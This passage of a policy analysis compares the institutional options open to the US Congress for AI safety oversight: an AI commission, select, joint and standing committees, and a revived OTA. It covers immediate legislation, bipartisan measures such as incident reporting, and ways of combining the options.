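House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members and plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. A caucus is informal and cannot issue subpoenas, so after another incident like the one at Hugging Face, it would know only what its contacts chose to share.

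### Legislating at once

Some lawmakers see no need for a new body. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Anna Paulina Luna (R-Florida) wanted a special session on AI. Congress already had dozens of AI bills to consider (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

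A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued for legislation in the Fortune article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Developers have no clear legal obligations and agencies have no formal direction, so the public cannot tell who is responsible for overseeing the most advanced systems. Only a law can fix that, so the problem would remain while a commission studied it.

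Delay may also make AI models harder to oversee. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is becoming more difficult to understand why they act as they do. A law that depends on auditors understanding a model could therefore be less effective if Congress passed it in 2028 rather than 2027.

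Ted Lieu, who sponsored the 2023 bill for a commission on AI regulation, now wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. He told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that "it can be done in a lame duck session", according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post.

The number of bills does not show how much members agree, though. Common Dreams lists both Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan among the ten House members who signed the September letter urging immediate legislation. Trahan's office announced the letter in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Two months later, Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision of their bill. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while others prefer tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting,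 according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

Wiblin suggests starting with measures both parties already like, some of which he thinks could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. One would require AI companies to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by China. He is less sure about protections for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports to Congress and kill switches, but sees signs of very broad support for them too. Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills it has to pass.

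These measures hardly need a commission. The stronger ones, such as requiring government approval before a model's release, are the most likely to provoke a veto. Wiblin doubts that, at today's level of concern, Democrats could win over enough Republicans to override a veto without weakening the rules so much that they were not very useful.

A commission would be worth the delay if its report could win over those Republicans or change Trump's mind. A report signed by respected conservatives might persuade some of the Republicans. But Congress would first have to pass a bill to create the commission, and Trump could veto it. If supporters had enough votes to override that veto, they might already be close to having enough for a moderate safety bill.

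### How the options compare

The table compares Baird's commission with the four other places where Congress could do the work. Immediate legislation would normally go through the standing committees.

| Option | Earliest start | Expertise | Power to compel evidence | Power to move a bill | Independence from industry | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Commission | After a law and appointments | Outside experts and AI developers | If the law grants it | None | Weak if developers vote | Closes after reporting |
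| Select committee | January 2027 in the House | Lawmakers and hired staff | If its chamber grants it | If its chamber grants it | No industry members, but campaign donations | Often ends with a change of majority |
| Joint committee | Once both chambers agree | Lawmakers and hired staff | If Congress grants it | Only under special rules | Same as a select committee | Depends on its mandate |
| Standing committees | January 2027 | Uneven | Yes | Yes | Same as a select committee | Permanent |
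| Revived OTA | After a spending law and hiring | Permanent specialists | Through its board of lawmakers | None | Strong if publicly funded | Long, if Congress keeps paying |

Standing committees do best on speed and formal power. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), who began collecting lawmakers' plans to investigate technology companies in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, noted that Democrats would gain subpoena power on January 3. Under current rules, the chair of the House Oversight Committee must consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena but does not need that member's consent. Committees can also act quickly without new powers. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in public on December 3, five weeks after The New York Times reported on his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent.

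But giving one chair so much power has a drawback. Rep. Jim Himes (D-Connecticut) complained that the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee had kept the subject out of private interviews with Huang, and promised to pursue it next year. A committee investigates what its chair chooses, and the other party may reasonably discount its findings. On a commission with equal numbers from each party, neither party could exclude a subject so easily, though either might be able to block a subpoena.

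Lawmakers are also subject to industry influence. In *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, Bolden reports that more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries after the election, asking them to deny AI-related chairmanships to members who took money from the industry's political action committees. The groups accused one of these PACs, Leading the Future, of spending millions to defeat regulation. Retired officials and academics have no campaigns to pay for, so a commission made up of them would have an advantage over committees. Baird gives up part of that advantage by offering seats to AI developers.

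None of the five is as durable as a law that creates a regulator and gives it duties. A select committee can disappear when control of the House changes, and the OTA lost its funding after 23 years even though the law that created it remained in force.

### Combining them

Baird wants Congress to set up the commission while it considers legislative options, rather than choose between studying and legislating. Van Hollen's plan also combines the two, with enforceable rules first and a longer-term framework later, but he would have lawmakers rather than a commission develop that framework.

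The standing committees could begin with measures that have broad support, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, while a commission worked on the disputed ones. Mandatory incident reports would give the commission evidence that companies now share only voluntarily. Congress would have to agree in advance which subjects it would legislate on without waiting for the commission.

A commission and a revived OTA would also complement each other. The commission could begin with temporary staff, some of whom could move to the OTA when the commission closed, so that Congress kept the people who knew the subject best. This would ease one problem with earlier commissions, whose former members had to find private money to keep working on their proposals.

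Combining a commission with a select committee makes less sense. Both would exist because AI spans committee jurisdictions, and they would need the same witnesses, scarce technical staff and time from committee leaders. A House select committee could be at work in January, months before a commission had its members. If Democratic leaders overcame the chairs' objections and created a select committee with power to write bills, it could take up Baird's four questions itself.

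A standing committee would still lack outside members, but it could appoint them to an advisory panel without a new law, as the Senate Finance Committee did in 1995 to study the Consumer Price Index. The committee could use its own subpoenas to get the documents the panel needed. The senior Republican on the committee would have to choose half the panel. Otherwise the report would be another Democratic proposal, and the Republicans whose votes it was meant to win would have little reason to read it.
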